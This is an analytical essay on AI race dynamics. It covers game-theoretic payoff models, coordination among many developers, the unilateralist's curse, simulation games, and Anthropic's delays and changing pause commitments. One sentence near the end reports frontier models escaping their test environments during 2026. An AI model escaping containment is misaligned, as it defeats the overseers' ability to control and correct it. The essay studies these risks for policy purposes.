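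If the rival is going to rush, you have a strong reason to rush too, because being first means less risk and a better world for you. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk. Carlsmith thinks a more favourable world order could easily not be worth that.

Whether rushing is worth it depends on how bad the rival's order would be, and Carlsmith does not put a number on this. We can count extinction as 0, your own order as 100, the rival's as 40 and the shared order as 70, halfway between them. If neither country rushes, you can expect 0.9 × 70, or 63. Rushing alone gives you 0.5 × 100, or 50, so you would rather hold back if the rival does. If the rival rushes, holding back gives you 0.4 × 40, or 16, while rushing too, with even chances of winning, gives you 33. The game is therefore a stag hunt, since each country does best by doing what the other does.

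Now suppose you think life under the rival would be no better than extinction. The shared order is then worth only 50 to you, and a mutual slowdown gives you 45. Rushing alone still gives you 50, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The switch comes when the value you place on the rival's order falls below about 11. Fear of losing can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma here because holding back leads to a world that the rival helps to shape, whereas in the LessWrong model it never can.

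Some governments may think this way. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that states put their own survival first and would consider being at an enemy's mercy as bad as extinction. They still think the race is a stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma", because of two further dangers. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack before the system was finished, and a government or company that controlled superintelligence could overpower its own country's democratic institutions. In the example above, a separate 10% chance of an equally ruinous war would lower the value of rushing alone from 50 to 45, and any higher chance would make the race a stag hunt again.

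### Changing the assumptions

In the LessWrong model, each side's payoff is 0 if nobody builds. But a halt could delay new medicines and leave people to die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. If winning is worth 10 and doom −90 as before, valuing a halt at −5 for each side raises the threshold from 10% to 15%. Carlsmith, however, expects a slowdown to end in safer development. If that prospect makes a halt worth 5 to each side, the threshold falls to 5%.

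The model also assumes that the first system decides everything, so the side that comes second can neither recover nor do further damage. If the loser could recover, perhaps by stealing the winner's technology, the prize for coming first would be smaller and the threshold lower. If the loser's system could also escape control, joining a race would add to the danger. In the extreme case, each side's system has an independent 20% chance of causing doom. When both build, the total chance is 36%, and the payoff for each falls from −18 to −32.4. Refraining alone gives −26, so holding back is now better even when the rival builds. With these payoffs, this holds whenever each system's risk is above about 11%. Real failures would probably be linked, because rivals use similar methods, so the truth should lie between this case and the original model. Carlsmith also notes that if the failures are not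 fully linked, slowing down may be the only rational choice for both sides.

There may be another reason not to race against a rival who is racing. Grace built a spreadsheet in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and some of its safety work helps the other side. In one of her examples, the opponent puts everything into speed, and uncontrolled AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom. Your best choice is still to work only on safety. You then have no chance of winning, but half of the benefit of your safety work goes to the opponent, who will win. This depends on the rival using your research, which a hostile state might not trust.

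Governments may be choosing how fast to build advanced AI more than whether to build it. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that one of two countries will certainly develop AI that can replace people at most economic and military tasks. Each country can develop it at a normal pace or speed up at the expense of safety. If either speeds up, both suffer a shared harm. Despite the report's title, whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the numbers. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a careful country has a 25% chance of beating a hasty one. Speeding up against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%, a gain worth 2 (a quarter of the difference between 10 and 2). If the shared harm is below 2, the game is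 a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 2, both countries would rather go at the normal pace together.

The rivals may also be unequal. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause to make development as safe as possible. A state that pauses may still come first. The team includes two people from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, but its formulas leave room for a race. If the states are equal, the winner takes everything and they are fairly certain what superintelligence requires, the formulas give these results:

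| Cost of catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of a safe win | What two equal states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Race whatever the other does |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Do what the other does (a stag hunt) |
| Above about 8.9 | Pause whatever the other does |

If the leading state has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, it pauses whatever the other does once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The weaker state keeps racing against a paused leader until a catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad. Between those two thresholds, the leader pauses and the weaker state tries to overtake it, so a halt could fail even though the stronger state wanted it and would have paused alone.

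Two states that disagree about the risk can face the same problem. If one thinks the risk of doom is 20% and the other thinks it is 5%, the second will build whatever the first does, so the first does best by building too. Such disagreements become more serious when there are more than two players.

### Playing more than once

Rivals in a real race choose repeatedly and can react to each other. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, repetition can make cooperation possible because each side can threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats. The threat works if both care enough about the future and do not know which round will be the last. But Abraham and colleagues point out that the arrival of the technology ends the game, and nobody can punish a rival who has already won. In their model, cooperation is easier when the breakthrough is unlikely in any given round and careful development brings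 large benefits in the meantime. The threat is therefore weakest when both sides think the breakthrough is near.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of it, a disaster could strike and end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is intermediate, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria, much as in a stag hunt. If it is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because even a firm whose rival never slows down would gain by staying at the safe level for a while before racing again.

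The intermediate case shows how a race can continue when both firms would prefer to slow down. In one example, the leading firm slows to the pace of safety research until its rival catches up, then races again because the rival never stopped racing. It earns just 1.5% or so less than if it had raced from the start, but a firm that cares only about profit would still race. The firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of disaster, but Fudenberg and Koh note that they would slow down more readily if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

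### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

All of these models allow for a prisoner's dilemma when the danger is small compared with the prize. Many people in power may see AI that way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader who believes this and thinks the talk of extinction is exaggerated would want to build alone, which is also the better choice under the formula given those beliefs.

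Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a stronger version of the argument in 2024, in a passage the LessWrong post quotes. He thought governments would take the danger seriously only when they understood how powerful superintelligence was, and that they would then also see that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good. On this view, the discovery that raises *p* also raises *W*, so fear alone may never take a government past the threshold.

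Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its makers would be most likely to lose control of it. Anyone who believes in the enormous prize should therefore also believe in an enormous risk. This is a good answer to someone who accepts the prize and dismisses the danger, but it does not settle whether the prize or the risk grows faster, and the formula depends on that.

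The value of the prize is also disputed. One reader of the LessWrong post objected that winning might be more good than doom is bad for someone who hopes to use the resources of the universe for what they value. The reader added that getting superintelligence soon could decide whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. If winning were three times as good as doom is bad, the threshold would be 75%. The author replied that government leaders are not yet thinking about longer lives, although the heads of AI companies may be.

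RAND has also published a more pessimistic model, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026). It starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. New weapons, the chance of a preemptive strike and even repeated play make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and the loss of control. Root's model and the LessWrong post have opposite starting points, but in both, a large shared danger is what could make restraint rational.

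The game may not be a prisoner's dilemma if the danger is very small and each side would gain more by winning than it would lose if its rival won. Both sides would then rather race than have nobody build, so they would have no reason to want a halt, and better enforcement would not help.

### How sure each side has to be

Even in a stag hunt, a state that refrains while its rival builds gets the worst result, so it needs some confidence that the rival will refrain too. In the matrix for a 20% risk of doom, a state that builds instead of refraining loses 10 if the rival refrains and gains 8 if the rival builds. Refraining is therefore the better choice if the state thinks the chance that its rival will refrain is more than 8 in 18, or about 44%. In general, the confidence needed is (1−*p*)*W* / (*p*|*D*|). It is about 90% when the risk of doom is 11%, just above the threshold, and about 11%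 when the risk is 50%.

Katzke and Futerman make the same point without the numbers. They conclude that checks on a rival could be good enough even if they were far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. That is true if both sides see a large danger. Two governments that were only just worried enough to want a halt would each need to be nearly certain that the other would comply.

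The fear of losing matters here, even though it doesn't affect the threshold. The LessWrong post is a rebuttal to Hunter Ash, who warned that a rival might build in secret, succeed in controlling its system and leave you with no way to respond. The post is right that this fear cannot turn its stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because it gives neither side a reason to break a halt that the other keeps. But it does make a halt harder to trust. At a 20% risk, if losing is worth −30 instead of −10, the confidence you need in your rival's restraint rises from 44% to about 62%.

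Even a government that would gladly refrain may build if it thinks its rival mistrusts it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that fear their rival may be a type that never stops. Two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever when each is confident that the other is not that type.

A laboratory experiment suggests that people respond to what their rivals do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired more than 300 people and had them choose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe kind after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind tended to choose it more than those who were ahead. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference. The players risked only their own winnings,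 not a shared disaster, and the researchers found the effect of the opponent's behaviour only after their original predictions had failed. The experiment is modest evidence about governments, but it fits the idea that a sign of restraint from a rival may encourage safe development more than another warning about the danger would.

Such signs are harder to read when developers keep their best models private. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before each firm sees its rival's progress. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before the other can react. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short enough, but if the risk is high enough, they can do so however long the delay.

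## Many actors, mistaken beliefs and partial information

Two rivals who agree about the danger can settle on restraint if each trusts the other enough. But more than two companies and states are trying to build advanced AI, they disagree about the danger, and they keep much of their work secret. Restraint is harder when there are more actors and when they disagree. The effects of secrecy are mixed, because some kinds of ignorance make a race safer.

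### The least restrained actor

A halt on superintelligence works only if everyone able to build it holds back, because a single builder would expose everybody to the danger. The outcome therefore depends on the least restrained actor, not the average one. Suppose ten actors could build it and each independently has a 95% chance of refraining. The chance that all ten refrain is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With two actors it would be about 90%, and with twenty about 36%. For a 90% chance that all ten refrain, each would have to be about 99% likely to refrain.

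The chance that at least one actor starts building grows over time. If each of the ten actors has a 95% chance of refraining each year, the chance that none has started after five years is about 8%.

The weakness of this arithmetic is that it assumes the ten act independently. Suppose five are companies in one country and five are in another, and each country has a law against building superintelligence that is 95% likely to hold. There are then two chances of failure instead of ten, and the halt has about a 90% chance of surviving. This is a strong reason to want governments involved, even for someone who trusts governments no more than companies.

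Having more actors also makes each one more reluctant to be the first to refrain. In the two-player stag hunt with a 20% risk of doom, it was rational for a state to refrain only if it thought its rival was at least 44% likely to do the same. With nine rivals, the same payoffs and an equal chance of winning for everyone who builds, it has to be about 91% confident that each of them will refrain. If every actor were 95% reliable, it would be rational for all of them to join a halt even though it had a 40% chance of failing.

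Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions the common belief that coordination is incredibly hard. She points out that four of the people who seem to be giving in to the AI race also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. If only those four had to agree, and each was 95% reliable, the chance of success would be 81%. But the longer a halt lasts, the more actors have to agree, because algorithmic progress brings the technology within reach of more of them.

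### The unilateralist's curse

Someone may go ahead with something dangerous even when nobody is competing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member could take a step that affects everyone. All of them care only about the common good, and each judges separately whether the step would help. If it would do harm, some will think it better than it is and others worse, and one person who is too optimistic is enough to make it happen. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse. In one of its examples, many people could have released rabbits in Australia and had not, but in 1859 Thomas Austin released a dozen or two in the belief that they could do little harm.

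To put this in numbers, let *V* be the true value of the step, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each actor's estimate is *V* plus a random error, and *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, so that *F*(*x*) is the chance of an error below *x*. An actor mistakes a harmful step for a good one when the error is larger than −*V*, which has a probability of 1 − *F*(−*V*). If there are *N* actors, the probability that at least one of them makes this mistake is:

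*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so that a typical error is about as big as the harm. A single actor would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten. This happens even though no actor is selfish or biased and their average estimate would usually be about right, because the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to rise as the group grows.

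AI developers fit this description only partly. They read much of the same research, so their errors are not independent, which weakens the curse. But they also stand to gain from building, which gives them a reason to be too optimistic. In the model, it makes no difference who takes the step, whereas each developer tends to think its own system would be safer than a rival's. And there is a curse only if building is harmful; if it is beneficial, it is good that one willing actor is enough.

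Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They can start by sharing their evidence, and can also correct their own estimates by asking what the step is probably worth if everyone else has looked at it and declined. In one example, where good and bad steps are equally likely and the evidence is fairly noisy, a lone actor should go ahead if the estimated value is above 0, each of two actors only if it is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1.

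The remaining option is to "comply in action, defy in thought", keeping one's own opinion but letting the group decide. Even a rule that the tallest member decides would remove the curse, because one person is as likely to underestimate the value of the step as to overestimate it. A majority vote is better, since a few extreme opinions cannot swing it. Deferring to national law is not enough when the effects are international, because the curse then applies to states instead of companies, and the country with the most favourable view of the step is the most likely to allow it.

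Who gets a vote also matters. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to take the step leaves out anyone who never acquired the ability because they thought the step was a bad idea. A vote among frontier developers would have this fault, since people who thought nobody should build superintelligence had good reason not to found a company to build it.

The obvious objection is that the group can be wrong. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admit that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they call embarrassing. They reply that we may remember the lone actors who were right better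 than those who were wrong, and that scholars in the past may have been so deferential that a little extra defiance did them good. The public might well have voted for Ellsberg's leak if asked. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, remarks that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting.

Galileo's case is a poor guide to superintelligence because a group that wrongly builds it may not get the chance to change its mind. A group that wrongly holds back can still build it later, despite any losses from the delay.

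Groups can also go wrong because one member can block something good. Bostrom and his co-authors give the examples of vetoes in the United Nations Security Council and of treaties that take effect only if every signatory ratifies them. Requiring unanimity would stop a reckless member from acting alone, but it would also let an overcautious member block a good decision. If a halt were as good for the world as the step above was bad, and ten well-meaning states each had to approve it, the same arithmetic gives an 82% chance that at least one would wrongly refuse. The same would be true of lifting a halt that had served its purpose, if every member had to agree.

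### Actors who see no danger

The people in these examples agree about what would count as harm and are willing to listen to one another, which may not be true of some actors in an AI race. Carlsmith points out that an actor who does not believe in the danger may be in neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma. It is not in a stag hunt because it will rush ahead whatever the others do, and it is not in a prisoner's dilemma because it would turn down a deal in which everyone slowed down.

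To see this in numbers, let winning again be worth 10 and losing −10, and take a state that thinks the risk of doom is zero and that it has a 60% chance of winning a race. These are its payoffs as it sees them:

| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **It refrains** | 0 | −10 |
| **It builds** | 10 | 2 |

It does better by building in either case, and it prefers a race (worth 2) to a halt (worth 0). If the same state comes to believe there is a 5% risk of a doom worth −90, it will still build regardless of what its rival does, but a race is now worth −2.6, so it would accept a halt that bound both sides. With these payoffs, it begins to prefer such a halt to a race when it puts the risk at a little over 2%.

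A government therefore needs to be only somewhat frightened to be worth negotiating with. A government less frightened than that does not want a halt, so others would have to persuade it that the danger is real, offer it something in exchange, or penalize it for building.

A single actor of this kind can also lead the rest to build, since the best reply to a rival who is certain to build is usually to build too. Nine governments that would gladly hold back could end up racing because of a tenth. How much the tenth matters depends on how close it is to being able to build superintelligence. A denier with few chips and little talent leaves the others plenty of time.

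### How much safety racers give up

Developers also decide how careful to be. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assume that every team races, and they work out how much safety each will sacrifice to be first. Each of *n* teams is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that the AI works is equal to that team's safety level. If it doesn't work, there is a disaster.

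A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But lowering safety also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, which matters in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is lower. The risk of disaster is 1 minus this safety level.

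The formulas for better-informed teams are longer, but they come from the same kind of balancing. Let *µ* be 1, so that a team can gain as much by dropping every precaution as by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. The chance of disaster is then:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
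| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more hostility between them both raise the risk. Less obviously, so does knowledge of capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut precautions to stay in front. Teams that know nothing about capabilities have neither reason to take risks. The risk falls as capability counts for more relative to risk-taking (a higher *µ*). If it counts for enough, and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

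These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that no team can stay out of the race and that the smallest lead guarantees victory. Abraham and colleagues also object that it leaves out the incentives to invest in the race at all. The directions of the effects are more useful than their sizes, and they suggest that merging projects or reducing hostility could help even if nobody agreed to stop.

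*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies states that trade safety for speed in a race for a dangerous military technology. It finds that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a larger chance of victory. It also finds that when states learn more about their rivals, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. Publishing a rival's progress could therefore reduce competition in a lopsided race but increase it in a close one.

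Inspections during a halt can still be worthwhile. They would mainly check whether a rival was keeping its word, and Abraham and her co-authors stress that a threat to punish cheating is useless if nobody can detect it. The danger is that inspectors may also learn how far along the rival is, and that both sides would race with that knowledge if the halt then collapsed.

A state that is behind may still decline to use a risky technology. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a leader and a laggard who must decide whether to use a technology before they know how to make it safe. In their model, the laggard uses the technology while still behind only if the two are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable.

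### When rules help

Penalties can deter haste when the shared harm it causes is too small to do so. In the two-country RAND model by Abraham and her co-authors, a country that speeds up while its rival is careful gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), where *A* and *B* are the payoffs for coming first and second and *x* is the chance that a careful country beats a hasty one.

With the earlier payoffs of 10 and 2, and *x* at 25%, that gain is 2. If the shared harm is 1.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and hurrying leaves the country 0.5 better off, so any penalty above 0.5 would make it prefer to be careful as long as its rival was careful too. In 2021, Han and colleagues examined rewards, punishments and sanctions among competitors, and Abraham and colleagues cite that work as evidence that such incentives can promote cooperation.

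The model has only two countries, and they hold the same beliefs about the risks and rewards. It also counts the shared harm once, whether one country speeds up or both do. The harm therefore deters only the first country to speed up, since a second adds nothing to it. This may be enough when there are two cautious countries, but in a group of ten, one impatient country would remove the deterrent for the other nine. Abraham and her co-authors say that future models should include, among other things, more players and differing perceptions.

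### Playing out the race

Since 2018 researchers have run a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, which has many of the features these models leave out. Players form four teams, usually the governments of the United States and China and one technology company from each country. Each turn represents two years, in which the teams choose policies and research to fund, and they can keep either secret. Near the end, a team that has built the most advanced AI rolls dice to find out whether the AI is safe.

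*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. The other 38 were for existing groups, including university courses, think tanks, student societies, insurers and four groups from AI companies. Most of these had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

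Players in the study agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a "few" games (the study gives no exact rate), and defections were common even then. After a treaty, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity chose to cheat. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In almost every game, facilitators offered the team with the most advanced AI a chance to delay its release. No team ever did so because of an imminent safety concern, although many players knew the risks well.

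Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that good endings in the games almost always required coordination, and that pausing before the most advanced AI arrived often helped, though they thought such caution might be less realistic. Players had the best prospects when they saw the problem early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification. Deals rushed through at the end of a game usually failed.

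There are good reasons not to read these results as a forecast. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions and wrote the study. They completed records for only 17 of the 43 games. They also designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which makes it unsurprising that companies often did. Most players were young, educated and from Europe or North America, so the finding that "China" behaved more consistently than "the United States" is about how such people imagine China.

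More experienced players can also make moves that raise the risk of conflict. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely.

The games are most useful for finding ways an agreement might fail. Players repeatedly thought of hidden research, stolen models and last-minute attacks, and real governments could think of them too. The games are much less useful for estimating how often governments would do these things, because a game lasts only about four and a half hours and players don't suffer the catastrophes their cheating brings on.

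## Restraint by companies: alone, on condition, and under national law

No team in the role-playing games delayed its most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, but real companies sometimes hold back. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would start training its next generation of models at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that catch misuse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company wants the extra weeks to protect the next model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that it might lengthen.

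### Spending a lead

Anthropic is waiting for the sake of safety, which reduces whatever lead it has. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

To use a lead well, a company has to know how long it is. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 40% if a careless rival finishes first and 20% if a careful company does, and that each month the careful company spends on safety lowers its 20% by one percentage point. If it knows that it is six months ahead, it can spend nearly all that time on safety and lower the risk to about 14%. If it knows only that its lead is between two and ten months, with every length equally likely, it should spend just two. Each further month would lower the risk by another point but add a 12.5% chance of losing first place, and losing it would raise the risk by more than 20 points. The lowest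 risk the company can reach is then 18%, although its average lead is still six months. Knowing more about a rival therefore makes this race safer, unlike the one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled.

The benefit also depends on what the company does while it waits. If its researchers spend six weeks inventing better training methods, the next model will be late but more capable, and the safety work may be no closer to keeping up. Dozens of Anthropic's engineers and researchers have moved from making its models more capable to working on safety and security, and the company is transferring more than 100 others, including some of the most senior people in capabilities work. These transfers are better evidence of restraint than a new starting date, because they take people away from making models more powerful.

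Anthropic's share price jumped at the news of the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company had first sold shares to the public on 19 November. The rise was about 8% in early trading, according to an investor's newsletter, *AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading proves little, but it is some evidence against the idea that investors always punish a company for holding back.

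### Dropping out

A company that leaves the race gives up far more and cannot know how much time its exit will gain. Its rivals carry on, and they may hire its engineers and rent the chips it no longer needs. In the earlier invented example, the careful entrant's departure would raise the total risk from 30% back to 34%, unless weaker competition lowered the risk from everyone else by about four points.

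The case for dropping out therefore depends heavily on how other people react. If a leading company closed its most profitable project because it thought the work too dangerous, legislators and its rivals' employees would have to take that more seriously than another open letter. People could easily attribute the same decision by a struggling company to failure.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could do so safely. Outsiders will find it hard to hold the company to this promise, because only its leaders can say when their beliefs have changed.

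Amodei expects to do more good by staying in the field and setting an example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to mention this to the companies they turned down. He says after a few such conversations the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He acknowledges that a company in the lead can do more to raise other companies' standards, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

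The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to this strategy in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He thinks Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate. He also points out that Amodei thinks a company can set an example without being in first place, though with less force. If so, the Race to the Top gives a company more reason to be a respected developer than to be the fastest one.

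### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once went further and promised to stop under certain conditions. In September 2023 it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which it described as a public commitment to a concrete framework for managing catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company would pause scaling or delay releasing new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures.

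Anthropic hoped that this would push its own staff to finish safeguards on time and encourage other companies to adopt similar policies. It expected the most demanding safeguards to be too much for one company, but hoped that by the time models needed them, the danger would be clear enough for governments to help.

Some of this worked. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require such frameworks by law. Anthropic introduced the third level of safeguards in May 2025, at a reasonable cost.

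But the tests were much less clear than the company had expected. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such trials end. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade anyone else to act. Governments also moved slowly, and some of the later safeguards looked impossible for a single company. RAND had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

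Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

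The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is large for AI that can dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong case that even the most powerful states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe, and that the company's own chief executive could not do so either. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development, systematic checks on its models' behaviour and public reports on the risks. It says it cannot alone guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. The difference already matters, because by late November 2026 Anthropic had announced that it met its own threshold for AI of this kind.

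Anthropic's argument holds against a pause that outlasts the company's lead, provided its rivals are less careful. It is weaker against a short pause, which may use up only part of that lead. It also omits the promise's effect on other people's expectations. A developer that withdraws a promise to pause gives its rivals less reason to expect restraint, and so less reason to hold back themselves.

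### Was it ever a promise?

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had long argued for policies of this kind, defended the change. He said he had always seen the first policy as an early version that might change almost beyond recognition, and he thought such policies were mainly meant to lead to regulation. He had written earlier that a company's commitments could include an escape clause, letting it stop following them if someone who ignored them was close to building more capable models. He also thought the political will to slow AI down had fallen well short of what he and others had hoped for, and that asking for too much could do harm. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it could not back out of its commitments.

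One critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. He thought a company that can change a commitment at any time has not committed itself to anything. Another said people had chosen careers because they relied on the promise, though Karnofsky had seen few specific examples. A third objected to treating political will as outside developers' control, since a frontier developer could help create it by telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable.

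The critics are more convincing about what the 2023 policy meant. Anthropic's own account of the change describes the old commitments as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Karnofsky's defence is stronger as an account of what he personally believed. But if he is right that everyone should have expected the policy to change so much, no rival could safely have relied on it. A company can use a promise it is free to rewrite to organise its own work, but such a promise is much less useful for persuading competitors to hold back.

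### The two-week wait

In November 2026, Anthropic added a promise that is more modest and easier to check. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security teams can use it immediately. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may grow longer. He wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait about 60 to 90 days.

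A wait of this kind slows research less than its length suggests, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research *g* times as fast, work that takes *w* days during the wait would otherwise have taken *w*/*g* days. The delay is therefore *w*(1 − 1/*g*):

| Length of wait | Delay if the new model makes research 25% faster | Delay if it makes research twice as fast |
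|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 3 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 12 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 18 days | 45 days |

A company gives up the most by waiting when each model is a big improvement on the last, which is also when people have the most reason to fear runaway self-improvement. The wait gives the company time to find faults in a model before using it to help build another. That time is worth having after a summer in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta escaped their test environments, as Johnson (2026) recounts in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

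### "If everyone else does"

Some company heads say they would do much more if others joined them. Hassabis offered to back a pause on this condition at Davos in January 2026, and Amodei made a similar offer on 6 December. He wrote that if there were a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", "yes, we should do it", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). He thought such a pause very unlikely, especially one that lasted long, but added that "we should try". China's foreign ministry responded with a general call for global governance of AI.

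According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), Amodei does not think the American industry should pause unless the pause is global. He considers it more realistic for democracies to slow their own development and constrain China with export controls and security measures, and for China to slow down because AI also threatens the Communist Party.

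Less than a week earlier, Amodei had called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". The two statements are easy to reconcile if he mainly fears that authoritarian states would build AI first. But he also gave two other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that it can be built safely, and these would count against a global pause too. Perhaps he thinks the extra year or two for safety research, which is his estimate of what a global pause might provide, would be worth the lost benefits.

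A conditional promise requires no action until somebody meets the condition. If every company offers to stop once all the others have stopped, none of them will ever have to stop, even if they are all sincere.

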